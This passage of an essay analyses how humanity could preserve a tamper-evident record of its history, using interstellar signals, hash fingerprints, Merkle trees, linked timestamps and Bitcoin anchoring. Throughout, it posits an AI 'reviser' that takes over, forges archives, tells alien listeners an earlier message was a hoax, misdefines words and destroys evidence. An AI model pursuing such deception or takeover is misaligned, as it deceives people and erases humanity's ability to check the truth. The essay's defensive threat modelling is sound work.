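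### How strong the signal would be

A signal spreads out as it travels, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. The sender can compensate with a dish, which concentrates the power in one direction. Arecibo's transmitter sent about a million watts, and its 305-metre dish made the signal as strong along the beam as if a transmitter of 20 trillion watts had been sending in all directions, according to *On this day in space! Nov. 16, 1974*. With that gain of 20 million, the beam covered only about one twenty-millionth of the sky.

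The same article quotes a claim by the SETI Institute, a Californian organisation that searches for extraterrestrial intelligence, that a dish of Arecibo's size could detect the message almost anywhere in the galaxy. Reading the message would be much harder than detecting it. Zaitsev worked out how many bits a second three radars could send across 70 light-years to an antenna with an effective area of one square kilometre. He got 1,000 for Arecibo, 550 for the Goldstone radar in California and 60 for Evpatoria. Other distances and antennas follow from the square law:

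bits per second = rate at 70 light-years × (70 ÷ distance)² × receiver's area in km²

Arecibo sent its picture toward the star cluster M13 at about ten bits a second. A square kilometre of antenna there could receive only one bit every two minutes. To receive the picture as fast as it was sent, listeners would need about 1,200 square kilometres of antenna, or some 16,000 dishes the size of Arecibo's.

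The Arecibo telescope can't send another message, because it collapsed in December 2020. *The Last Arecibo Message* (2024) describes a successor message that a team had designed for it. The estimates below use Goldstone's figures instead and assume a message sent at the same ten bits a second, which uses about 10 Hz of bandwidth.

| | GJ 273 | Andromeda galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 12.4 light-years | 2.5 million light-years |
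| Transmitter power | 480 kW | 480 kW |
| Sending dish | 70 m across | 70 m across |
| Wavelength | 3.5 cm | 3.5 cm |
| Bandwidth | About 10 Hz | About 10 Hz |
| Receiving dish needed | About 27 m across | About 5,400 km across |

Both estimates are best cases, since a real dish loses part of the signal and gas between the stars can distort it. The estimate for GJ 273 is still encouraging, because humans have plenty of dishes larger than 27 metres. If the listeners had a square kilometre of antenna, Goldstone could send them about 17,500 bits a second, using a correspondingly wider band. At that rate, the 200 GB that crashed on the Moon with Beresheet would take just under three years of continuous sending, so humans could send a substantial history to a nearby star.

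Vidal and colleagues mention a suggestion to send a large language model, so that the listeners could ask it questions without waiting decades for each answer. This would help satisfy their curiosity, but it would be a poor way to preserve evidence because such models sometimes invent answers.

A receiving dish in Andromeda would have to be wider than the Moon unless the sender used a stronger signal. Even if both sides had a square kilometre of antenna, the transmitter would need about 43 billion watts, roughly the output of 40 large nuclear reactors. The message would arrive 2.5 million years from now at ten bits a second, in a beam about 80 light-years wide that would cover only a small patch of a galaxy more than 100,000 light-years across. It might be worth sending a fingerprint of a few hundred bits this way, but not a library.

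According to Vidal and colleagues, one relay station halfway cuts the energy needed to send a message by half, and nine relays cut it to a tenth. However, the relays must first travel to their positions at less than the speed of light. They are also physical objects, so a reviser could eventually reach them, though too late to stop any message that had already passed through them.

### Whether anyone would be listening

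A message is also received only if someone happens to be listening when it arrives. The four messages in Zaitsev's list took about 37 hours to send in total, and anyone who points an antenna towards the Sun a day after a message has passed will miss it.

Humans don't listen attentively for replies either. The message to Altair should have arrived in about 2000, so a reply could have reached Earth from 2017. A Japanese team listened for one on 22 August 2023, for an hour according to Universe Today. A year has 8,766 hours, so if a single three-minute reply had reached Earth at some point that year, the team would almost certainly have missed it.

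Sender and listener could improve the odds of contact by timing their efforts to an event both can see, such as an exploding star. Zaitsev cites an estimate by Peter Makovetsky that this would make contact tens of times more likely. Makovetsky calculated timetables for several nearby stars, based on a nova that appeared in Cygnus in August 1975. A simpler method is to repeat the message for years, which is expensive but doesn't depend on the listener having the same idea. A pre-AI record could be repeated only until the takeover, because the reviser would then control the transmitter.

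### What the reviser could still do

The reviser could send its own account with far more power. A signal a million times as strong is readable a thousand times as far away. Listeners within range of the true account would get it first and the reviser's later, but those farther away would get only the reviser's. So would listeners at any star to which nobody had sent a true account, and the table above covers fewer than twenty stars and one cluster.

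The reviser could tell listeners who had heard the true account that it was a hoax. The history of such messages would make this claim more plausible. A Texan start-up organised the Cosmic Calls with public participation and later went bankrupt, and NASA beamed a Beatles song into space in 2008. The reviser could describe these projects accurately, then add that the long history of humanity sent in the 2020s was another stunt. It could also claim that the listeners had missed an earlier message that agreed with its own version. They could hardly rule that out unless they had watched the Sun continuously.

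Finally, the reviser could travel to the listeners. At 1% of the speed of light, the trip to GJ 273 would take 1,240 years, so the listeners would have had the true account for more than a millennium when it arrived. But the account's senders would not be there to defend it, while the reviser could answer questions, produce forged documents, offer gifts and adjust its story as it learned what the listeners already knew. If it could overpower them, it might also destroy their recording, although it would then have little reason to care what they believed.

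### What a listener could infer from the order

Suppose listeners at GJ 273 record one account from Earth in 2040 and a contradictory one in 2065. They can conclude that the first was sent 25 years before the second. The first author therefore had not seen the second account, while the second author may well have read the first and adjusted the story to fit. Like a letter written before a lawsuit began, the first account may be mistaken or vain, but it was not written to win the dispute.

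The order in which two accounts arrive doesn't show which is true, because the later one may be an honest correction of the earlier one. It also doesn't show that the first account is a pre-AI record. The listeners don't know when the takeover happened, and an AI might have secretly controlled the transmitter before anyone noticed. The Arecibo message almost certainly predates any such control, but it contains hardly any history. A message sent in 2026 could contain much more, but there would be some doubt about who wrote it.

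Even so, the reviser would have to be careful. If it told the listeners that humans had never sent a message, they would know from their own recording that it was lying. A reviser with the full transmission logs would avoid that mistake, but it couldn't avoid contradicting a message it had never heard of. A transmission that left no trace in any archive on Earth would therefore be especially useful, for much the same reason as an unlisted disc.

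The listeners might then want to warn someone else. That is harder, since they dated the recording by their own clocks and the reviser could accuse them of inventing it. Two civilisations that had never met but held the same recording would be much more convincing, which is a good reason to send the same account to many stars rather than only to the most promising one.

### Whether anyone should send such messages

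Many astronomers think nobody should send messages to other stars. Zaitsev recalls that Martin Ryle, a radio astronomer and Nobel laureate, publicly called for a ban soon after the Arecibo message. Michael Michaud, a former American diplomat who worked on the first rules for handling an alien signal, still worries about safety and points out that nobody knows how the listeners would react, according to Central Florida Public Media's *What comes next?* (2026). Digital Trends reports that Dan Werthimer, who searches for alien signals at Berkeley, compares sending messages to shouting in a forest before finding out whether it has tigers.

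Vidal and colleagues set out the argument in terms of game theory. If a civilisation fears annihilation more than it values any possible contact, its best strategy is to keep silent and attack whoever it hears. The conclusion follows, but the assumption already contains most of it. The argument also leaves out the chance that an attack would reveal the attacker's position to a third party.

Supporters have three main replies. Zaitsev observes that listening is pointless if every civilisation listens and none sends. Douglas Vakoch, president of METI International, which sent the 2017 message, argues that any aliens able to come here and do harm could already pick up stray television and radio signals, so a deliberate message adds no risk. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) likewise concludes that sending does not raise the risk in any unique way. Bill Diamond, president of the SETI Institute,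 expects that a civilisation able to survive the dangers of its own technology would probably have become benevolent.

Vakoch's argument is sound only if the aliens have very good receivers, because a deliberate signal is far easier to detect than a stray one, as *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017) notes. Diamond's argument is the weakest of the three, because a civilisation may survive by being ruthless. The takeover scenario is a counterexample, since it ends with a technologically advanced agent that has harmed everyone weaker than itself. *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* suggests that people's attitudes to sending messages generally reflect what they already believed about whether aliens would help or harm us, which seems right because neither side has observed any aliens.

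Sending a pre-AI record makes the choice more awkward. The record matters only if it reaches someone whose opinion the reviser has reason to care about. That probably means someone powerful, and powerful listeners are the ones Michaud fears. The record would be useful as a check only if an AI took over, but any danger from these listeners would exist either way.

Sending messages also raises the question of who may speak for Earth. Scientists complained in 1974 that the Arecibo message had been sent without broad consultation, according to National Geographic. Chelsea Haramia, a philosopher at Bonn, told Central Florida Public Media that senders risk misrepresenting humanity, other species and future generations, and acting without their consent. Vidal and colleagues add that senders can't take responsibility for consequences that may come hundreds or thousands of years later. The same objections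 apply to a 2025 proposal to warn other civilisations about AI.

The existing rules don't settle the matter. In 1989 the International Academy of Astronautics adopted a voluntary declaration on what to do after detecting a signal, and it has revised the declaration twice. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes a draft of the latest revision, under which scientists would consult the United Nations about any reply and send nothing until the consultation was over. The version announced in June 2026 keeps that policy, according to the SETI Institute (2026). Garrett and colleagues had invited more than 350 people to comment on an earlier draft, and 30 responded, so the rule represents the views of a small group of specialists.

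Moreover, the rule covers replies, and nobody has detected a signal to reply to. Vidal and colleagues find no policy that guides or limits first messages. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* describes unauthorised transmissions as impossible to prevent and recommends guidelines reasonable enough for senders to follow willingly. Diamond says nobody is currently sending messages because the practice is so controversial, but the European Space Agency had sent its waltz the year before.

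A few decades of consultation before sending an ordinary greeting would do no harm, but each year of delay takes a year off a pre-AI record's head start. If the takeover came before the consultation ended, the reviser could send the first full account of humanity to reach the stars.

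## Can cryptography fix what a record said and when?

A library's fingerprint is small enough to put in places that a reviser would find hard to reach, most of which can't hold the library itself. It fits on the corner of a disc on the Moon or in half a minute of a slow radio signal. The library can stay on ordinary drives, where people can read and copy it. If a reviser later edits the library, it will no longer match the fingerprint.

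### One file, then a whole library

Most systems now make fingerprints with SHA-256, a procedure that takes a file of any size and returns 256 bits, or 32 bytes.

Anyone can compute a file's fingerprint in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way to construct a file that matches a given fingerprint. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) conclude in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* that a fingerprint must come later than its document. If a file matches a fingerprint printed in a newspaper of 1 December 2026, someone had that file by that date.

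A single fingerprint can also cover many files. Suppose a library holds a census, an atlas, a newspaper and a novel. The fingerprints below are invented and only four digits long for readability.

| Step | What goes in | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Census | 4417 |
| 1 | Atlas | 9032 |
| 1 | Newspaper | 2856 |
| 1 | Novel | 7120 |
| 2 | 4417 followed by 9032 | 6391 |
| 2 | 2856 followed by 7120 | 1508 |
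| 3 | 6391 followed by 1508 | 8274 |

Cryptographers call this a Merkle tree, after Ralph Merkle, and the last number is its root. If the reviser changes one figure in the census, 4417 changes, then 6391, then 8274. With real fingerprints, the root is 32 bytes long, however many files it covers.

Someone who has only the census can prove that it belonged to the library if they also have two more fingerprints, 9032 and 1508, and know which side each goes on. They compute 4417 from the census, join it to 9032 to get 6391, and join that to 1508 to get 8274. Proving that one file belonged to a library of *N* files takes about log₂ *N* extra fingerprints, which is 30 fingerprints, or 960 bytes, for a billion files. A tree over the 339 billion web pages that Project Timestamper dated would need 39.

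Bayer and colleagues say "history just isn't interested" in most documents, and they compare the tree to a tournament in which local winners meet in regional rounds and only the world champion needs publicity. Some later trees also keep their entries in sorted order, so that a reader can prove a file was *not* in the library. If a reviser forged a diary full of human savagery, a reader could disprove the claim that it had been in that library all along, but the reviser could still claim that it came from a different one.

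### Who keeps the dates

A root doesn't establish a date until someone publishes it. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts with the obvious method, a digital safety-deposit box, in which a client sends a document to a timestamping service that keeps a copy and records the time. The client can keep the document private by sending only a fingerprint. If the service then adds the date and a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, it doesn't have to store anything. But a dishonest service can sign a false date.

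Their first remedy is to link the certificates. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe ask for timestamps in that order. Ben's certificate contains data from Ana's, and Chloe's contains data from Ben's. The service can't later insert a document between Ana's and Ben's, because Ben already holds a certificate that contains no data from it. It also can't give a document a future date, because the certificate would need data from requests that nobody has made yet. Anyone who doubts a timestamp can ask Chloe for her certificate, then ask the next client for theirs, and so on for as long as they like.

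Haber and Stornetta saw one way to cheat, by preparing a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. A human forger would struggle to recruit that many false clients, but a reviser that controlled the service and every client's files could fake the entire chain.

Their second remedy uses witnesses, and the document's own fingerprint chooses them. The fingerprint is the starting value for a random-number generator, whose output names *k* clients, and each of them signs the fingerprint and the time. If a share *p* of all clients would lie, a forger has to try about

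(1 ÷ *p*)^*k*

fingerprints before one picks only liars. With 500 witnesses and 90% liars, that comes to about 8 × 10^22 attempts. The scheme is very robust against ordinary corruption, but a reviser with everyone's signing keys has *p* = 1, and its first attempt succeeds.

Printing avoids the need to trust the service or its clients. Bayer and colleagues proposed putting each day's root in a newspaper advertisement, which libraries would then keep on microfilm. Roots had already appeared in the Sunday *New York Times* every week for more than two years, according to a message that May (1994) posted to a cryptography mailing list. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Attributes* (2024) notes that the newspaper is very unlikely to collect and replace everyone's copies, and that two differing copies would expose the change. A reviser might well collect them, but it would have to find every copy. If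 it missed one, an observer who saw that copy disagree with all the others would still have to work out which version was genuine.

### Services that keep each other's fingerprints

*Secure History Preservation Through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) extended the idea to services that don't trust one another. Its example is an accountant, Alice, whose client gives her figures and later denies it. The client may have erased its files or gone out of business, and the regulator may not trust Alice's timestamping service. She needs evidence that will still exist if the client doesn't, and that will convince someone who relies on a different service.

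Each service keeps a timeline that grows by one rule:

T(*i*+1) = h(*i*, T(*i*), f(S(*i*)))

- *i* is the number of the step, for example day 40.
- S(*i*) is the state of the service at that step. For a library, it could be everything in the collection that day.
- f reduces that state to one fingerprint. The root of a Merkle tree would do.
- T(*i*) is the timeline's own fingerprint at step *i*, which already depends on every earlier step.
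- h is the hash function, applied to the three items joined end to end.
- T(*i*+1) is the new fingerprint that results.

If someone alters a file from day 40, f(S(40)) changes, so T(41) changes, and so does every later value of T. A reader with a trustworthy copy of T(1000) can detect a change to any file from the thousand days before it.

Entanglement links two such timelines. Suppose a library in Iceland and one in Chile don't trust each other.

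1. Iceland signs its T(40) and sends it to Chile, along with a proof that T(40) continues the timeline Chile already knows.
2. Chile checks the proof and stores T(40) in an archive of other libraries' fingerprints.
3. Chile includes that archive in its own next step, say T(91), and sends Iceland a receipt that proves it.

The rule for each library becomes

T(*i*+1) = h(*i*, T(*i*), h(f(S(*i*)), g(E(*i*))))

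where E(*i*) is the archive of other libraries' fingerprints and g reduces it to one fingerprint. Everything behind Iceland's T(40) now provably came before Chile's T(91). If Iceland's library burns down, a reader who has saved the proofs can still place its records on Chile's timeline. The date becomes less exact, because the libraries exchange fingerprints only now and then. The computing cost is small. Maniatis and Baker estimated that a few hundred services could do this with 2 to 8% of the capacity of one PC each, and a proof that spans a billion steps takes at most 20 kilobytes.

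A dishonest library could keep two timelines and show one in Chile and the other in Kenya. That would make its own records hard to date, but it couldn't change the order of events recorded by two honest libraries.

The arrangement relies on the libraries having different owners. A reviser that had taken over every library at once could change a census from 2026 and recompute every later fingerprint in every library to match, because hashes are quick to compute. Three hundred libraries with daily steps produce about 11 million steps in a century, and an ordinary computer could redo them all within hours.

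But it would have to reach them all. If one disc beyond its reach carries Chile's T(91), that disc fixes Chile's records up to that step, Iceland's up to T(40), and those of every other library whose fingerprints Chile had received by then. So entanglement is most useful here because it lets one surviving anchor protect hundreds of archives.

### What a timestamp proves

A timestamp proves that an exact file existed by a certain date, but not that its contents are true or that it is any older than the timestamp. A photograph said to show 1945, with a timestamp from 2026, could date from 1945 or from the week before the stamp. Haber and Stornetta therefore treat a timestamp as evidence only that nobody has back-dated the document.

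To set an earliest date as well, the maker has to include something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's closing share prices. A pre-AI record mostly doesn't need this, since the observer mainly needs to know that the record is older than the reviser's power.

Because a fingerprint reveals nothing about the file, someone could timestamp a thousand incompatible histories of humanity today, keep them all secret, and in 2060 produce whichever one was convenient, with a genuine date. An AI planning a takeover could do the same. The defence is to publish the whole record when it is stamped, so that people alive at the time can object to it.

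Haber and Stornetta offer an argument that partly makes up for this. They call a document "tamper-unpredictable" if nobody knew, when it received its timestamp, that it would be worth falsifying. If a company stamps every memo on the day it is written, the memos are still credible years later, because by the time anyone knows which ones are incriminating, it is too late to change them. Likewise, nobody today knows which facts about humans a reviser would want to deny, so a broad pre-AI archive of parish registers, hospital accounts and weather reports is more convincing than a carefully written defence of humanity.

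The Global Authentic Memory Initiative works with Holocaust memorials. In an appeal for volunteers, it claims that anchoring a file in 2026, when few people can make undetectable fakes, is "fundamentally different" from anchoring it in 2030. A timestamp rules out every forgery made after it, so an earlier one rules out more. The initiative also shares Shapiro and Mattmann's worry that people will come to distrust old material that lacks proof of origin.

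The initiative is right that earlier timestamps are more useful, but there is no single date after which they stop being useful. Fake images of the camps were already common in 2025, so a 2026 timestamp alone can't rule out that a photograph is one of them. That still requires the archive's own history of the print. A timestamp from 2030 would still rule out forgery by an AI that took over in 2035. The case for hurrying is stronger in the takeover scenario than in the initiative's own, because nobody knows in advance when a takeover would happen, and no trustworthy timestamp could be made after it.

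### The price of rewriting Bitcoin

Some timestamping services now publish their roots in Bitcoin's ledger instead of a newspaper. The ledger is a chain of blocks, each containing the fingerprint of the one before. To add a block, computers called miners keep changing a number in it until the block's fingerprint falls below a target. In September 2026 that took about 5 × 10^23 attempts on average. Anyone who alters an old block changes its fingerprint, and must repeat the search for that block and all later ones.

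The chain's total work is on record. The developer achow101 (2026), in *contrib, kernel*, updated the figures built into Bitcoin's software, and a tester's check of the update gives a total that converts to 1.01 × 10^29 hashes by 9 September 2026. The best mining machines use 9 to 12 joules per trillion hashes, according to COINTURK's *Bitcoin ağ gücü 1 ZH seviyesine çıkarak yeniden yükselişe geçti* (2026), a trade news report. Therefore

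energy = 1.01 × 10^29 hashes × 9 to 12 × 10^−12 joules per hash ≈ 0.9 to 1.2 × 10^18 joules

That is 250 to 340 terawatt-hours, or about 1% of the electricity the world generates in a year. At 8 to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost 20 to 34 billion dollars. The real miners used far more energy because most of their machines were less efficient.

Time is a bigger obstacle than electricity. *Dificuldade de minerar bitcoin atinge o maior nível em 7 meses* (Exame, 2026) reports that the network's speed had recovered to just over 10^21 hashes a second by October. At that speed, all the existing machines would need 3.2 years to redo the chain. A reviser who controlled the world's chip factories could build ten times as many machines and finish in four months.

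A forger wouldn't usually need to redo the whole Bitcoin chain. To insert a false record dated March 2026, it could keep the chain up to the end of February and recompute the rest. An earlier update, achow101 (2026), in *kernel*, puts the total work done by 25 February at about 8.5 × 10^28 hashes. So 16% of all the work in Bitcoin's history took place in the next six and a half months, and redoing that part would take the present network about half a year. The last timestamps before a takeover would take the least computation to forge, and they might also be the most interesting.

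All this would stop almost any human forger but would be little obstacle to a reviser. An observer who checks the chain also can't tell in which century someone computed its roughly 10^29 hashes. However, a genuine block's fingerprint stored out of the reviser's reach would expose the substitute chain. Those 32 bytes would fix the contents of the whole ledger up to that block, along with every root inside it, including the one for the 339 billion web pages.

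### Forging the fingerprint itself

A reviser could instead keep the anchor and try to make a false file that matches it. How hard that is depends on who wrote the original.

In a *collision attack*, the forger makes both files. It searches for any two that share a fingerprint, gets the harmless one into the archive, and later swaps in the other. With a 256-bit fingerprint this takes about 2^128 attempts, for the same reason that a room of only 23 people probably contains two who share a birthday. In a *second-preimage attack*, the forger has to match the fingerprint of a file somebody else made, which takes about 2^256 attempts. The figures below are based on the mining machines of 2026 and the network's present speed.

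| Task | Hashes | Energy in joules | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redo Bitcoin from 25 February to 9 September 2026 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 1.4 to 1.9 × 10^17 | Half a year |
| Redo all of Bitcoin | 1.0 × 10^29 | 0.9 to 1.2 × 10^18 | 3.2 years |
| Find a collision | 3.4 × 10^38 | 3 to 4 × 10^27 | 11 billion years |
| Find a second preimage | 1.2 × 10^77 | 1.0 to 1.4 × 10^66 | About 4 × 10^48 years |

Finding a collision would take roughly as much energy as the Sun emits in ten seconds. No one confined to Earth could collect that much, but an AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar panels conceivably could. Finding a second preimage would take about 10^22 times as much energy as the Sun will produce in its lifetime.

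Fortunately, a reviser that wants to replace an honest record after the fact needs a second preimage. A collision helps only if the forger wrote part of the record before its makers fixed the fingerprint, which is a reason to be careful about files that AI systems produced. The false file also has to make sense. Haber and Stornetta estimate that only about one in 128^*N* strings of *N* bytes is acceptable English, which for 100 bytes is less than one in 10^210. Plain text therefore gives a forger little room, but images and PDF files can contain meaningless data that readers don't see.

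The table assumes that an attacker can only use trial and error, but researchers have found faster methods for older functions. In 1992 Bayer and colleagues gave MD4 as an example of a function that seemed reasonably secure. Three years later the German cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found collisions in it, meaning different inputs with the same fingerprint. Maniatis and Baker used SHA-1, and in 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published a collision for that function too, in the form of two different PDF files. No published method comes close to matching the SHA-1 fingerprint of somebody else's existing file, which is reassuring for old anchors, but these functions have existed for only a few decades and would have to last for millennia.

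If a hash function fails tomorrow, all the old timestamps made with it come into doubt, whereas bank transfers that relied on it yesterday are still valid. Haber and Stornetta's solution is to renew each timestamp before the old function fails, by stamping the document and its old certificate together using a new function. (In 1991 they thought that stamping the certificate alone was enough. Bayer and colleagues corrected this a year later, since a forger who can make collisions could attach the old certificate to another document.) But an honest person has to do the renewal, and after a takeover there may be none, so the first fingerprint has to last as long as the record does. A sensible precaution is to anchor two fingerprints made by unrelated functions, such as SHA-256 and SHA-3, which raises the anchor to 64 bytes but forces a forger to defeat both functions with the same file.

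Large quantum computers would weaken fingerprints without destroying them. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, reduces the second-preimage attack from about 2^256 steps to about 2^128, and the search is hard to divide among many machines. Signatures are in much more danger. Those in common use rely on problems such as factoring large numbers, which another quantum method, Shor's algorithm, solves quickly. A forger could use it to work out a museum's secret key from its public one and sign anything in the museum's name. The initiative in Munich lists the move to quantum-resistant signatures among its open tasks. Neither the dates in Haber and Stornetta's linked scheme nor a root on a disc depends on signatures. A signature timestamped before its key leaked also remains good evidence, because only the real owner could have made it then.

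An AI might instead find a mathematical shortcut. Bitcoin provides some indirect evidence about this, because miners search for SHA-256 results below a target. One bitcoin cost more than 80,000 dollars in October 2026, so a much faster search method would have been very profitable, yet miners were still spending heavily on electricity and machines. This suggests that nobody, human or AI, was openly using such a method. It is not evidence against an attack that its discoverer is saving for later, or against a way of making collisions, which wouldn't help a miner.

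### Archives that won't hold still

Fingerprints only work on files that stay exactly the same, and archived web pages often don't. Mohamed Aturban and colleagues at Old Dominion University loaded 16,627 pages from 17 public web archives 39 times each over 442 days. Each time, they computed a fingerprint of the page along with its images and style sheets. More than 88% of the pages gave more than one fingerprint, and about a sixth of those gave a different one every time.

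Almost all of these mismatches could occur without tampering, for example when an archive adds its own banner, an image fails to load, or a script fetches something different. These false alarms would make a real change almost impossible to notice, and a reviser could blame any mismatch on a banner. The solution is to fingerprint the raw files the archive stores, not the page it displays.

Even if a stored record matches its fingerprint, a reader may see something different. In 2017 Ada Lerner, Tadayoshi Kohno and Franziska Roesner showed how an outsider could change the appearance of old pages in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine without breaking into it. Some archived pages still fetched a script or an image from the live web, and others relied on a file that the archive had never saved. An attacker who acquired the expired web address that used to host the missing file could supply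 a new one containing a script. That script could rewrite the page in the reader's browser without changing the stored page or its fingerprint. A record that has to last should therefore contain everything it needs and fetch nothing from elsewhere.

Fingerprints detect damage but can't repair it, which takes another copy. LOCKSS, short for "Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", is a system from Stanford that lets libraries check their copies of journals against each other:

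1. One library sends a fresh random number to a sample of the others.
2. Each of them joins the number to its own copy and computes a fingerprint of the two together. The random number prevents a library from answering with an old fingerprint of a file it has since lost.
3. The first library does the same and compares the results.
4. If nearly everyone agrees with it, its copy is fine. If nearly everyone disagrees, it fetches a repair from another library. If the vote is split, the system alerts a human.

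The system needs no master copy, and it handles decaying disks and the occasional intruder well. It fails badly once the reviser controls most of the libraries. The others would outvote the last library with a true copy, and the system would treat that copy as damaged and replace it with the false one. A library that also held an anchor from before the takeover could ignore the vote.

Spreading the copies among many owners makes such a majority harder to obtain, and it costs less than one might expect. The digital collections of the Library of Congress total about 21 petabytes. Ten copies, or 210 petabytes, would fill 21,000 drives of 10 terabytes each, so 20,000 to 30,000 volunteers with one drive apiece could hold them. At 50 to 100 dollars per terabyte, the drives would cost 10 to 20 million dollars. If each drive lasts a decade, replacements would add 1 to 2 million dollars a year.

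Finding that many reliable volunteers is probably harder than finding the money. A few hundred universities, companies, churches and hospitals could store the files instead, and people who distrust one kind of institution might trust another. But ten copies of each file is not many if someone is trying to destroy or alter them all. If volunteers have to register, anyone who later tries to rewrite the record would also have a list of who holds the copies.

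### An anchor out of reach

The cheapest design combines these parts. The makers freeze an archive, compute its root, and put copies of the root in as many hard-to-find or hard-to-reach places as they can. They can then keep the archive itself anywhere. A root takes only 32 bytes, so it could go on every lander, in every deliberate signal to another star, and on any number of unlisted plates.

In practice the anchor has to be somewhat larger, because the observer needs to know how the makers computed it, and a description of SHA-256 takes several pages. Every copy of a file should also carry its own path through the tree, which takes about a kilobyte. Without that path, someone who finds a genuine census after the rest of the library is gone can't connect it to the root.

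This works very well against altering or replacing an archive. An observer could ask the reviser for the archive that matches the anchor. The reviser could hand over the true one and reinterpret it, or say that it no longer exists. But it couldn't produce a false archive that matched, however many it forged.

The anchor itself needs a date, because its thirty-two bytes don't show when they were computed. A reviser could compute the root of its own false archive, engrave it on a disc and leave it on the Moon for the observer to find. The observer would then have two anchors, each with a matching archive. A signal is easier to date, because whoever received it knows when it arrived. Putting copies of the anchor in several unconnected places also helps, if the reviser knows of only some of them.

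The design's main weakness is that a reviser that can't forge the archive can still reach and destroy it, and the 32-byte anchor can't be used to rebuild it. At most, the observer would learn that something was missing, but not how large the archive had been or what it was about. The reviser could also claim that the number was a serial number or a decoration. Storing a few megabytes of actual content beside the anchor, including population tables, maps and a short history, would cost little more, and that content would survive along with it.

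## Could a future observer understand the record and tell it from a forgery?

A population table is useful only if the finder recognises it as a record rather than decoration. Zander Rose, a former director of the Long Now Foundation, told Scientific American that someone who found a CD in a thousand years might wear it as a necklace. Surviving humans would probably recognise writing, even in a script they couldn't read. An alien civilisation would first have to notice that the disc or signal was a message.

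A future observer might recognize a record as a message from statistics alone. *Local Compositional Complexity* (2025) describes a score for patterns built up from smaller neighbouring patterns. The score identified the Arecibo message as a probable message without any information about what humans or antennas look like. It also nearly identified the right layout, rating 77 rows by 22 columns about as highly as the correct 73 by 23. The wrong layout only makes the human figure lean to the left.

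### Pictures and primers

Frank Drake tried an early version of the Arecibo message on nine colleagues in 1962. Heller (2017), in *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media*, reports that only one answered, with a coded picture of an olive in a martini glass, so he had evidently seen that the message was a picture. About a year later, an electronics engineer who had found the puzzle in a magazine for amateur code-breakers sent Drake the solution.

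Heller's own test was much larger. On 26 April 2016 he posted 1,902,341 zeros and ones on social media as a mock signal from a star 50 light-years away. The total is 7 × 359 × 757, so the digits fill seven pages of equal size. Page one is a frame that marks the edges. Pages two and three teach the notation by counting from 0 to 756 and listing the first 757 prime numbers. The other four are pictures, each under two numbers that give a length and a time. To help readers find the units, page four shows a wave and gives the signal's wavelength, which anyone receiving it would already know. Readers can then use the units to work out from the next picture that the senders are 2.45 metres tall and live for 180 years.

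He received about 300 messages in under six weeks, 66 of them with correct solutions. About half of the solvers had worked without outside hints, and two were still at school.

Busch and Reddick (2009), in *Testing SETI Message Designs*, tried a message with no pictures. Michael Busch wrote about 75,000 bits, and Rachel Reddick decoded them, mostly with pencil and paper. He had removed 10 to 20% from the beginning, since a listener would probably tune in late. She worked through it in this order:

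1. Two strings occurred far more often than any others, and in almost equal numbers. She took them for opening and closing brackets.
2. Statements with the same number on both sides gave her the sign for "equals", and statements with different numbers gave "does not equal".
3. Worked sums gave her addition, multiplication and the rest of arithmetic.
4. Ratios that are the same everywhere, such as the proton's mass divided by the electron's, gave her units of mass and length. She found this step from mathematics to physics the hardest.
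5. With units she could read descriptions of atoms, then of the Sun and its planets, including one whose air contains a lot of oxygen.

All this took her about twelve hours. Five undergraduates also tried, for an hour at most. Three found the brackets, and two of those got as far as whole numbers. Reddick decoded one of the Cosmic Calls, which consist of pictures, far more easily, because she only had to adjust the width of her text window. But pictures with roughly the same content took up two and a half times as many bits.

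The Golden Record has a built-in decoding check. NASA's *The Golden Record Cover* explains that the record's first picture is a circle, so a finder who decodes it as an ellipse knows the proportions are wrong.

These are encouraging results for human readers. All the solvers had grown up among human pictures and mathematics, though, and Heller concedes that a blind test is impossible on Earth. The messages also described things any radio astronomer would already know from physics. The evidence is less encouraging for harder subjects. In May 2023 a spacecraft at Mars sent Earth a coded message as part of an art project. Some 5,000 volunteers extracted it from the radio data in ten days, according to *'Alien signal' sent from Mars decoded by father-daughter team*, but a father and daughter then needed more than a year to turn it into an image. The image shows five amino acids, the SETI Institute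 reports. A human artist had made it for human readers, but its meaning was still unknown when Nicioli described the solution for CNN in *Alien-like signal from 2023 has been decoded*.

*A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2011) predicts that richer messages will be harder for strangers to decode, which fits these cases. A population figure beside a picture of a human is among the simplest historical records to understand, so the lie that only a few million humans existed is among the easiest to contradict. A sentence like "they asked to leave and the AI refused" would be much harder to convey with a primer built from physics.

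### The reviser as interpreter

These readers did not learn from anyone who wanted to mislead them, but a future observer might. In the takeover scenario, the reviser may be the only surviving expert on human languages, and an observer in a hurry would ask it for help.

Suppose a hospital ledger lists 1,000 patients, with "discharged" beside 960 of the names, and a reviser of history teaches that "discharged" meant the hospital disposed of the patient's body. An observer who has only the ledger would conclude that hospitals killed nearly everyone who entered. A few thousand other documents would show that this definition is false, because in them discharged patients write letters, go back to work and return a year later with the same complaint. To keep the false definition, the reviser would also have to change the meanings of "letter" and "work", and its definitions would soon stop making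 sense.

A large record therefore protects the meanings of common words fairly well, but protects tone and genre much less well. The reviser could translate every sentence of a newspaper correctly, then add that the paper was satirical, or that the government made editors print cheerful stories. Human newspapers of both kinds existed, and few sentences in the paper would contradict the claim. Including a statement that the record is honest may not help, because readers may not believe it. In the early 1990s a team at Sandia National Laboratories proposed marking nuclear waste dumps with frightening faces and a notice that nothing valuable lay there. Rose thinks a warning seal is the worst thing to put on something buried, because thieves take it as a sign of gold.

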